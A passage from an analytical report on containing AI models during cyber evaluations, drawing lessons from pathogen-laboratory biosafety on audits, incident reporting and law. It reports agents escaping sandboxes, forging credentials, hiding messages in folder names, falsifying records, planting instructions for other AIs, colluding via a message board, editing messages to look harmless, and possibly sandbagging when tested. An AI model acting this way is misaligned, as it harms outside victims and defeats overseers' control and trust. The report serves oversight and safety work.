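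3. *Let the model try.* Anthropic also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by attempting to get out. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally all this happens inside a second sandbox. Staff should then rebuild the environment from a clean copy, because anything left behind could help a later run, as leftover keys did at OpenAI.

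4. *Confirm that the tasks have solutions.* Anthropic asks its partners for this check too. The most convincing method is to carry out a known solution in the finished environment, under the same instructions that the model will get. That would have exposed the UK institute's contradictory instructions as well as Anthropic's unreachable targets. When nobody knows a solution, as in a search for new vulnerabilities, evaluators can at least accept "I found nothing" as a proper answer.

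5. *Rehearse the shutdown.* The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells operators to test their emergency procedures and make sure they can isolate systems. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations by task or type of agent, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. A good drill would begin with an unexpected alert at night and include the decision to stop, because that is where OpenAI's response failed in June.

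6. *Repeat after any change.* A new tool, a new firewall rule or an update to a shared service should all trigger fresh tests, as reprogrammed ventilation does in a laboratory. So should a new model, even if nothing else is different. OpenAI plans regular automated tests by its own models and, eventually, continuous ones that also cover supporting services.

The list of paths is the easiest part to get wrong. In 2014 staff at the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room. An inventory check would have missed them because they weren't on the inventory. Evaluators should therefore compare their list with records of network traffic, which may show connections that nobody remembers making.

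The third step assumes that the model will try its best and report honestly. A model might miss a flaw during the test and find it later, or find it and not report it. Supervisors can guard against unreported success by judging the result from the outer sandbox's logs and ignoring the model's own account. If the model doesn't try its best, they can do little except compare its attempt with those of other models.

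### What a passed audit proves

An audit can close only the paths that somebody thought of or found, and a capable model may find another. OpenAI's rebuilt package service strongly supports this objection. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents made three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the service, and it blocked all three. An auditor watching then would have seen the barrier working, but about 35 hours later an agent reached the public internet.

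A longer search by the model would have had a better chance of finding the flaw first, but perhaps not a good one. Suppose that a flaw is so hard to find that only one run will find it, that the audit includes 100 probing runs, and that 1,200 evaluation runs follow, roughly the number of agents on OpenAI's main message board. If all the runs are equally likely to find the flaw, the chance that a probing run does so is 100 in 1,300, or about 8%. A model that is trying to get out should do better than one that is busy with a task. If each probing run is ten times as likely to find the flaw as an evaluation run, the chance rises to 45%, and reaching 90% would take about 1,080 probing runs. The factor of ten is a guess, but the calculation shows why Anthropic recommends probing "at length" when hundreds or thousands of runs will follow.

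Checking known escape paths is still useful because they cause accidents, as Irregular's open connection did for three developers. Laboratories check their filters every year, even though air might also leak through an unknown crack.

Auditors can test for an escape without knowing its route, as laboratories already do. Smoke at the foot of a door shows whether air is flowing outwards, whatever the cause. In a pressure decay test, engineers seal a room, change the pressure inside and time how quickly it returns to normal. A fast return reveals a leak, even if nobody has located it. The equivalent for a sandbox is a recorder on the far side of the last barrier, on equipment that the model cannot alter. If the sandbox is meant to be closed, any traffic that reaches the recorder shows that containment has failed. Anthropic suggests the second sandbox as a precaution for the probing, but it would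 also work well as a detector.

A sandbox normally needs one connection, to the servers that run the model, and the recorder could miss unexpected traffic hidden among the expected traffic there. A clean recording also shows only that nothing got out during the test, so the recorder should stay on during the evaluation itself. OpenAI's plan includes independent alarms for attempts to bypass its network controls, and decoys that no legitimate task would touch.

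It is better still to have fewer paths to audit, for instance by replacing a package service with a fixed copy of the packages.

### Who should do the auditing

In terms of skill, the developer is the obvious choice to inspect its own containment. Its engineers know the systems, can read every configuration file and don't have to share secrets with outsiders. But they work for the company that wants the evaluation results. They can also overlook a whole area, as Anthropic did with evaluations, where it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact.

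An outside evaluator such as Irregular knows the environment it built, but it can't see everything on the developer's side, and its deadlines are short. It would also be checking its own work. Both parties should run the checks, and neither should be the only one to do so. A written agreement should specify who tests which path.

A government institute could in principle have the independence and legal powers of a laboratory inspector. The UK AI Security Institute also has the skill. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models it assessed between 2023 and 2025. But the institute had left internet access on in its own cyber range, which led to attacks on real people, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic accepting its criticism on internet access after that.

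That incident doesn't disqualify the institute. The CDC exposed its own staff to anthrax in 2014, yet five years later its inspectors did valuable work at Fort Detrick. A more serious problem is that the institute runs the same kind of tests it would be auditing, a conflict that GAO criticised in the CDC and APHIS. The US Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1974 by moving regulation from the commission that also promoted the industry to a new agency. A less drastic answer is to have another body audit the institute. The NCSC has the expertise, but it helped to design the institute's new controls, so it would partly be checking its own advice. GAO found the same problem in the United States, where CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew the most about human pathogens.

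That leaves independent firms, perhaps licensed by the government. Hurel and colleagues describe a young but growing field that includes METR, Apollo Research (which specialises in models that deceive their developers) and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (which works on audits). Such organisations depend on developers for access and sometimes for income. A licence could forbid an auditor from selling evaluations to a company it audits, and could let a regulator choose the auditor while the company pays.

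Developers will worry that inspectors could expose their secrets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss similar risks from people who test models. They warn that evaluators could leak information, including details of a company's security, and that those who work for several companies could carry know-how between them. They think developers can probably manage these risks with accounts that expire automatically, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries use. The argument is reasonable, although it rests on practice in those industries rather than on trials at AI companies.

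A containment auditor needs the network map, the list of permissions and the record of past faults, but not the model's weights or training data. The developer's staff can operate the model while the auditor watches it probe the sandbox. Together, the documents would be very useful to an attacker, so having the auditor read them on the premises, without taking copies, seems a fair compromise. Auditors should still share some of what they learn at one site with others. An auditor who had found the open connection at one of Irregular's customers could have warned the other two.

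Limited time also makes auditing harder. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers often get only days with a new model, and that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an auditor can do most of the work before the model arrives, including a first round of probing with an older model, and needs the new model only for the last round.

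The most workable arrangement probably resembles the one in laboratories. The people running each evaluation would carry out all six steps and keep the records. A licensed auditor or a government inspector would approve each new environment, return unannounced at least once a year, and repeat some of the tests instead of just reading the paperwork. The visits should concentrate on the most dangerous evaluations, as GAO had to tell the select agent programme to do with its own inspections, and the results should go to somebody senior enough to stop the work.

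An auditor also needs the power to stop unsafe work. The CDC could close the laboratories at Fort Detrick because the law let it suspend their registration. Without such a law, contracts can provide some of this power. Anthropic, for example, can refuse to send its unreleased models to a partner that fails an audit, but this gives no one similar power over Anthropic itself.

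## Reporting incidents and near misses

Some barriers will fail even when auditors check them carefully, and other organisations can learn from a failure only if somebody reports it. Anthropic found its open connection because OpenAI had chosen to disclose a break-out. Pathogen laboratories have had reporting duties for decades, and two of their worst lapses show how a report can stall before it reaches anyone who could act on it.

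### What laboratories must report

The US select agent regulations and Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act are binding law, while the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are a condition of funding. The NIH guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, meaning DNA or RNA assembled in a laboratory.

| | US select agent rules | NIH guidelines | Canadian law |
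|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft, loss, or a release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers | Significant accidents, illnesses, problems or violations in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | An incident that has caused disease or may have done so; also accidental releases and missing pathogens |
| Deadline | Immediate notice, then a form within seven days | 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | Notice without delay; for exposures, a follow-up report within 15 or 30 days, depending on the pathogen |
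| Recipient | CDC or APHIS, plus the police for a theft or loss | NIH's Office of Science Policy | Public Health Agency of Canada |
| What is published | Yearly totals that do not name laboratories | No regular summary, though outsiders have obtained reports under freedom-of-information law | A yearly analysis of exposures and their causes |

Some laboratory infections trigger neither American rule. For example, tuberculosis bacteria are not a select agent, so neither rule applies when a technician catches an ordinary strain at work, although a doctor must still report the case to health authorities. Canada's trigger depends on what happened to the worker, so a serious case is harder to miss.

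The select agent programme and Canada both ask for a quick warning and a fuller account later. This is sensible because on the first day staff usually know that something has gone wrong but not why.

### Two reports that stalled

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University climbed partly into a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella* to clean it. She fell ill, and in April doctors diagnosed brucellosis. University staff knew about the diagnosis but did not report it to the CDC. They also did not report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to another select agent, the bacterium that causes Q fever.

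The Sunshine Project then asked Texas A&M for its safety records. The university reported the brucellosis in April 2007, a year late, and the Q fever results became public that June. The CDC stopped all the university's select agent work, and its inspectors found further violations, including unapproved experiments. In 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty, a record for the programme at the time.

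GAO told Congress in 2007 that the case showed a need to remove barriers to reporting, and that laboratories were confused about what counted as an exposure. Some of the confusion was genuine, because antibodies in a worker's blood show that the person was exposed to a microbe, but not when or where. That confusion doesn't explain the failure to report the brucellosis, which was a diagnosed illness in someone who worked with the organism that causes it.

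The second case happened at the CDC itself in January 2014, when a scientist in its influenza laboratory handled a mild strain of H9N2 bird flu on the same day as H5N1, a bird flu that kills poultry and has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The work should have taken at least 90 minutes, but the scientist finished in 51, and H5N1 got into the H9N2 sample. In March the CDC sent the sample to an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died.

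The poultry laboratory told the CDC's influenza staff about the contamination on 23 May. The agency's leaders did not find out until early July, about six weeks later, while they were dealing with the anthrax accident. Staff apparently thought they had nothing to report because the virus had stayed inside high-containment laboratories. Its containment was lucky, since the people handling the sample did not know what was in it. The CDC closed the influenza laboratory, halted shipments from all its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and put a senior scientist in charge of laboratory safety.

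The OpenAI message board case resembled the CDC's, because what staff had seen did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. At Texas A&M, the information reached the university's safety staff but went no further. A deadline backed by a fine addresses the Texas A&M problem, but the CDC's needs a rule that tells the person at the bench, or on call, what to pass on and to whom.

### Penalties and protection

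Reports of thefts, losses and releases rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, according to CDC scientists. Nobody can tell how much of that rise, if any, the Texas A&M penalty caused, because the programme was also publishing clearer guidance and reminding laboratories of their duties during those years. The suspension may have frightened other universities more than the fine did, because it stopped research for months.

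The best-known evidence for protecting people who report comes from aviation. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also allowed punishment for failing to report. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

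These figures show that protection leads to more reports, but not that it leads to fewer accidents. The reports also come from individuals, who mostly fear for their jobs. The Chatham House paper by Ross and Harper describes the same fear in laboratories, and adds that many accidents are recorded locally but never reach national authorities. An AI company also has to consider its customers, investors and possible lawsuits. Protection would probably persuade its engineers more than its lawyers, so the company itself needs to face consequences for not reporting.

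Maximum fines differ widely between California and the European Union. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that California's new law applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above that threshold, one such fine is at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Union can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

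### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The table below compares the three disclosures. The date of the UK institute's publication comes from Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the disclosures in August.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 26 May: agents reach the internet through the package service. 11 July: break-in at Hugging Face begins | April, later corrected to January | 25 July |
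| First internal signal | About 26 May | 23 July | 28 July |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | The institute's general security monitoring |
| Affected parties told | 20 July: 9 days after the break-in began, about 8 weeks after the first signal | 27 July: 4 days after the first signal, at least 12 weeks after the April events | GitHub: within 7 days of the alert |
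| Published | 21 July: 10 days after the break-in began | 30 July: 7 days after the first signal | 4 August: 7 days after the alert |

Each organisation acted quickly once it understood what had happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. The long delays came before then, and for different reasons. Anthropic took months to notice anything, whereas OpenAI's staff had noticed something in May.

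Lowenstein Sandler said it took "days" to identify OpenAI's incident, which was fair given the evidence available in early August. Three weeks later, OpenAI published its technical report, which included the sightings from May and June. An honest first report can still give the wrong impression, so regulators should expect corrections and make them easy to file.

A later Anthropic incident had the same kind of delay as the company's first incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model under test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by two months, while a strict deadline for telling victims might have shortened it by a few days.

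Outsiders have found some incidents that the companies' monitoring missed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and made roughly 18,000 posts on it over two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Independent researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. Any reporting system should therefore accept reports from victims and researchers as well as developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) make a broader case for independent reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They point out that people can now run capable agents on openly available models without any frontier developer monitoring them.

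### What the law required in December 2026

**California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
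- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the 2026 incidents came near that scale or injured anyone, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause covers deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

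A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to its deception clause, and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to make models attack test software. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials, hid messages in folder names and sometimes falsified their own records, so one can reasonably argue that they deceived OpenAI outside any test of deception. The state could still answer that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

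The other three clauses have no exclusion for evaluations. If a model under test killed someone after its developer lost control of it, the developer would have to report it, whether the test was its own or a partner's. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The main gap in California's law is its high threshold for severity, which lets a model break into several companies without triggering a report as long as nobody gets hurt.

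In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. It proposed covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the attacks on Hugging Face and on the organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents. It might have missed the UK institute's worst incident, the attempt to plant malicious code in a public project. It would probably also have missed the near miss from which a regulator could have learned most, the June takeover of OpenAI's own package service, because the proposal concerns harm to others.

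New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no reports in December 2026. It will require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred triggers the duty to report. This should make it harder to delay a report until an investigation is complete. According to the chart, the Act also exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

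New York's final law shares several of California's definitions, including the requirement that deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The summer's incidents therefore probably would not have qualified for reporting in New York. If they had, the state would have received the reports faster.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for most of the other harms.

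The Code comes closest to covering the 2026 incidents because it includes cyberattacks involving a model, and its deadlines do not depend on who was running the test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki, but the European Commission would not say when.

These duties still leave a large gap. As TNW points out, they begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, so OpenAI had something to report even on a narrow reading of the duties. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had nothing to report. Developers' unreleased models are often their most capable, so this exemption covers some of the most dangerous tests.

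Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on advanced AI were still before Congress or in draft in early December.

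The voluntary guidance has the most useful definition of a control incident so far. Hoefer explains that one occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines near misses separately. The events OpenAI's staff saw in May would have qualified.

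But the definition applies only if the operator had set up a control. The UK institute had allowed open internet access, and Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could look for the flag. Either could argue that the models compromised no control, because there was none. Evaluators who set fewer controls would then have less to report. A better reporting trigger would also include any unauthorised action against a real person or system, even if the evaluator hadn't forbidden it.

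The three laws place duties on companies that develop or supply models, so they do not bind a government evaluator like the UK institute, which does neither. California's law also excludes lawful US federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the institute's incident had been serious enough, Anthropic might have had to report what Mythos 5 did, but only after hearing about it from the institute. To its credit, the institute chose to publish. In biosafety, the select agent rules require reports from the CDC and the Army, as they do from a university.

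### A report form for evaluation incidents

Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes could all use a single form, such as the example below. Each field would have helped with a past failure.

| Field | Why it belongs on the form |
|---|---|
| Who saw the first sign, when, and whom they told | OpenAI staff saw the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. |
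| Dates of the first event, its discovery, and notice to each affected party | Anthropic's delays came before discovery and OpenAI's mostly came after its first signal, so they need different remedies. |
| Outside people and systems affected, and who has not yet been reached | Anthropic had reached only two of three victims when it published. |
| Traces an outsider would see, such as addresses and account names | The address of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, but the two companies made the connection only on 20 July. |
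| Containment intended, and containment found | Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their sandbox was closed. |
| Each barrier that failed, and the one that held | The select agent form had no category for failed inactivation until 2017, so officials could not easily find the cases. |
| Model and version, whether released, and safeguards removed | European duties may not cover an unreleased model. |
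| Total runs on the set-up, and number affected | Laboratories rarely record how much work they did, which makes accident rates hard to calculate. |
| Supplier of the environment, and its other customers | One open connection at Irregular affected three developers. |
| Instructions given, and whether the task had a solution | The UK institute's instructions sometimes ruled out the intended solution. |
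| Logs kept, and who or what could alter them | Mythos 5 edited its public messages to look harmless after a reviewer challenged it. |
| Changes made before testing resumed | OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. |

The field on logs should also record whether investigators had the model's full reasoning. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the UK institute had only summaries supplied by the developers, which may not accurately reflect what the model wrote.

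Evaluators would have to file a form for three kinds of event: a model acts without permission on a real person or outside system; a model gets past a barrier, even if it stays inside the organisation; or staff find a barrier missing or open, even if no model used the gap. Evaluators could report unused gaps in a batch every three months. The first two kinds of event need a short notice within 72 hours and the full form within 30 days. The evaluator should tell victims as soon as it has good reason to think they are affected.

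The 72 hours should start when any employee or contractor recognises the event, because leaders at both the CDC and OpenAI learned too late. Under that rule, OpenAI would have owed a notice by about 29 May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if the May sighting was too vague to require a notice, responders had established by 27 June that agents were using the package service to move around the network, so a notice would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. The notice would have helped only if someone who received it had read it and asked why the test was still running.

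The form applies only to confirmed events, such as a successful connection from a closed sandbox to the internet. Hacking tests set off alarms constantly, and a regulator that received every alert would soon stop reading them. Evaluators will still file many reports at first, as Danish air traffic controllers did, and a regulator should be more suspicious of an evaluator that runs thousands of tests and never files a report than of one that files many.

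When an outside firm runs the test environment, both the firm and the developer should report incidents and near misses. The reports should go to a body that does not run such tests itself, just as APHIS now inspects the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC does not inspect its own.

Somebody also has to collect the reports in one place and sort them consistently. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry, with a shared set of categories, for incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI. The registry would build on systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program but cover more organisations. A registry for cyber evaluations could use the same design. The two might share a section for events relevant to both, such as a model under test taking control of laboratory equipment.

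Public databases compiled from news articles are a poor substitute for direct incident reports. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, dates Anthropic's incidents from April to July 2026, which leaves out the one in January. It also classifies them as harm to property and reputation, and an engineer can't tell from that classification which barrier failed.

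### What should stay confidential

A full public report on an escape would help attackers, so evaluators need to withhold some details, most clearly any unpatched flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about the June flaw on 6 July so that JFrog could repair its product, and the details became public only later. Public reports should also leave out working passwords, the answers to test tasks and the names of victims who do not want publicity. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Much of this material stops being sensitive once the flaw is fixed or the password is changed, so the regulator should review each withheld item on a set date.

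The public should know from the start which developer and evaluator were involved, when the incident happened, what kind of barrier failed and whether outsiders suffered harm. Current laws make less public. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals each year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Anonymity makes more sense for hundreds of pathogen laboratories that might attract thieves than for a handful of well-known AI companies, and Anthropic would not have learned from a yearly total that it should check its sandboxes. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee complained in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually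 complying" with the law.

Legal risk is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew and when could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other evaluators. The European Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that does not stop anyone from using the report's contents against the company. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports.

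A safe harbour for incident reports should be narrow, because under a broad one a developer could report every mistake and then claim that nobody may hold those mistakes against it. A narrow one could prevent a regulator from basing a fine on a report filed promptly, while leaving victims free to sue and investigators free to obtain the original logs. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

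Companies that share information voluntarily also tend to withhold what would embarrass them most. OpenAI let outside researchers study its agents but not its own response, which is why GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Employees could help fill that gap. California's law protects whistleblowers at AI developers, so an on-call engineer who thinks a test should stop can report the concern if managers disagree. Staff at an outside evaluator such as Irregular probably don't have the same protection, although they may be the first to see that a connection is open.

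## Where the comparison fails and what tighter containment costs

Tiers, audits and reporting duties suit AI evaluations less well than they suit pathogen laboratories. AI models, unlike microbes, can plan, and while a government can close a laboratory, few governments have much power over the organisations that test AI models. Stricter containment could also make the tests less informative. That loss would outweigh the added safety if it led developers to release dangerous models with weak safeguards.

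### Accidental leaks and deliberate searches

A virus usually escapes a laboratory only when a spill coincides with a gap in the next barrier. Suppose a culture spills on 1% of working days and the room's airflow independently fails on 1%. Both happen on one day in 10,000. A model that keeps testing its sandbox may find a gap on any day one exists, which is one day in 100 if gaps are as frequent as the airflow failures. Applying the laboratory's accident rate to the model could therefore underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

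*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) recommends treating cyber-capable agents under test as hostile software. In its repeated random simulations, based on the OpenAI incident, strong network isolation reduced the opportunities to escape, but weak credentials and permissions still left other routes. Monitoring shortened an agent's stay but did not close the route it had used. Such simulations depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions, so they are better for comparing controls than for estimating how often models escape.

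The objection has less force when a path to the internet is already open. Two of the three organisations that disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 had left such a path open, one by mistake and the other on purpose. *Five Things*, a newsletter on biosecurity and AI, makes the same distinction when it describes Anthropic's models as having noticed an open door (mattsbiodefense, 2026). Laboratories have a long record of such mistakes, and their remedies, such as testing a barrier before relying on it, work whether or not anything is looking for a way out.

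But the two-out-of-three ratio is a poor guide to future failures. The same newsletter mentions earlier reports from 2026 of a Claude model that broke out of its sandbox and emailed an Anthropic researcher, and of a model at Alibaba that escaped and started mining cryptocurrency. Evaluators will also fix the openings left by carelessness first, so a growing share of the remaining failures should involve flaws that a model discovered. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents broke out of it. The record of pathogen laboratory accidents is a good source of minimum precautions, but evaluators of highly capable models will need more.

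### What remains after a run stops

A virus copies itself, so an outbreak can grow for weeks after the laboratory closes. A model's actions normally end when staff stop the run, which might seem to justify lighter containment than pathogens require.

But stopping a run doesn't undo what the model has already done. PyPI's security systems removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but by then the model had obtained a security firm's credentials. In the OpenAI incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The UK institute had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

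Some of what a model leaves behind could also spread. UK AISI reported that one of its agents tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and carry them out. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on OpenAI's message board and set a six-minute deadline. This kind of contagion is weak because it works only if other agents read the message and act on it.

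Copied weights would be much closer to a virus. Whoever held them could run as many copies as their hardware allowed, and the developer could not switch those copies off. None of the three disclosures involved copied weights, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out.

An evaluation needs a clean-up plan as well as a way to shut it down. Laboratories decontaminate rooms and trace the contacts of infected staff. Evaluators may have to cancel credentials, delete accounts and warn everyone who downloaded a file. Their job is easier than a doctor's in one respect, because changing a stolen password makes every copy of it useless at once, but they cannot recall data that strangers have already downloaded.

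### Rules without much law or evidence behind them

The UK AI Security Institute has no power comparable to the one the CDC used to stop work at Fort Detrick. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. An inspector who might lose access after a critical report is in a weak position. The European Union gained powers in August 2026 to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, but its AI Office has few people to use them. mattsbiodefense cites a figure of 145 staff, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly on regulation and compliance.

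Evaluators can adopt standards before a law requires them. The CDC published its advisory manual in 1984, but Congress didn't order rules on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens until 1996, and then mainly out of fear of terrorism. Developers can already put containment requirements into contracts, as Anthropic has done, and legislators can later adopt the ones that prove useful.

Laws can also contain poor definitions. In July 2026 the US health department published a policy on gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities. mattsbiodefense complains that some of the policy's seven categories seem broad enough to cover routine work, such as making a harmless microbe resistant to an antibiotic, while the policy generally permits the purely computational design of new biological agents. A legal definition of a dangerous cyber evaluation might similarly cover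 a student's capture-the-flag exercise but miss a training run, even though OpenAI's agents first learned to misuse the package service during training.

Ross and Harper found that many biosafety measures have no evidence behind them, so AI developers could copy expensive measures that don't work. But evaluators can run experiments that would be too slow or dangerous with pathogens. In a closed simulation, they could randomly assign runs to two versions of a precaution, such as two wordings of the scope rules, and count how often the model tries to leave the simulation.

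The number of runs evaluators need depends on how common the behaviour is. At the 21% rate seen for Mythos 5 at the UK institute, about 185 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a precaution that halves the rate, using the usual 5% significance level. At Anthropic's overall rate of one affected run in 23,500, the same experiment would need more than a million runs in each group. Evaluators should therefore study attempts inside simulations, where attempts can be made common enough to count, instead of waiting for real incidents.

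### What an offline test can miss

Developers use cyber scores to decide how strong a released model's safeguards should be, so a score that is too low can lead to safeguards that are too weak. Suppose a developer applies its strictest safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of difficult tasks. A new model solves 40% offline but would solve 60% with internet access. The developer releases it with lighter safeguards, and criminals who run it with internet access get the stronger performance. The developer may discover the mistake only when someone traces an attack to the model. If it has published the weights, it cannot add effective safeguards afterwards.

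Such a mistake could do far more harm than the incidents of 2026. Keeping a test offline protects a few bystanders now, but it may leave many people open to attack by criminals using the released model.

Older experiments show how much test conditions can change a score. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, cites one in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives another example, in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

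Both examples are stronger evidence for careful testing than for internet access. Vulnerability descriptions are short, so evaluators can copy them into the sandbox, and they can install a better harness there too. The loss comes from material that nobody thought to include. Evaluators can reduce it by logging every outside request that the sandbox blocks, adding the useful items and rerunning the test.

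Internet access can also raise a score for the wrong reason. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies the OpenAI incident as one in which the models got information about the answers during the test without using the ability it was supposed to measure. Once online, some agents read ExploitGym's public code, which made the flags easy to work out. A real company does not publish code that reveals its secrets, so a flag obtained this way is poor evidence that the model could attack a company.

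Developers can also allow for the possibility that a score is too low. If the developer in the invented example thinks that internet access could raise the score by up to 20 percentage points, it can apply its strictest safeguards at 30% instead of 50%. But strict safeguards obstruct defenders as well as attackers. Siddik describes how commercial models' guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analysing real attack commands and malicious code, because the guardrails could not distinguish incident response from misuse.

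Test results can also be wrong if a model recognises that it is being tested. The model might deliberately do badly at hacking, which would again lead to weak safeguards, or it might behave better than it would elsewhere, which the replay studies did not rule out. Tight containment probably makes tests easier to recognise, since few ordinary tasks rule out a search engine and include a long list of forbidden networks.

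Evaluators could measure ability in an openly artificial sandbox with reduced safeguards, and study conduct separately in a convincing simulation with the model's usual safeguards on. A model could still defeat the ability test by hiding what it can do. Extra training on known vulnerabilities might reveal some hidden skill, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that evaluators have no training examples for kinds of attack that humans haven't discovered.

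### What malware laboratories can add

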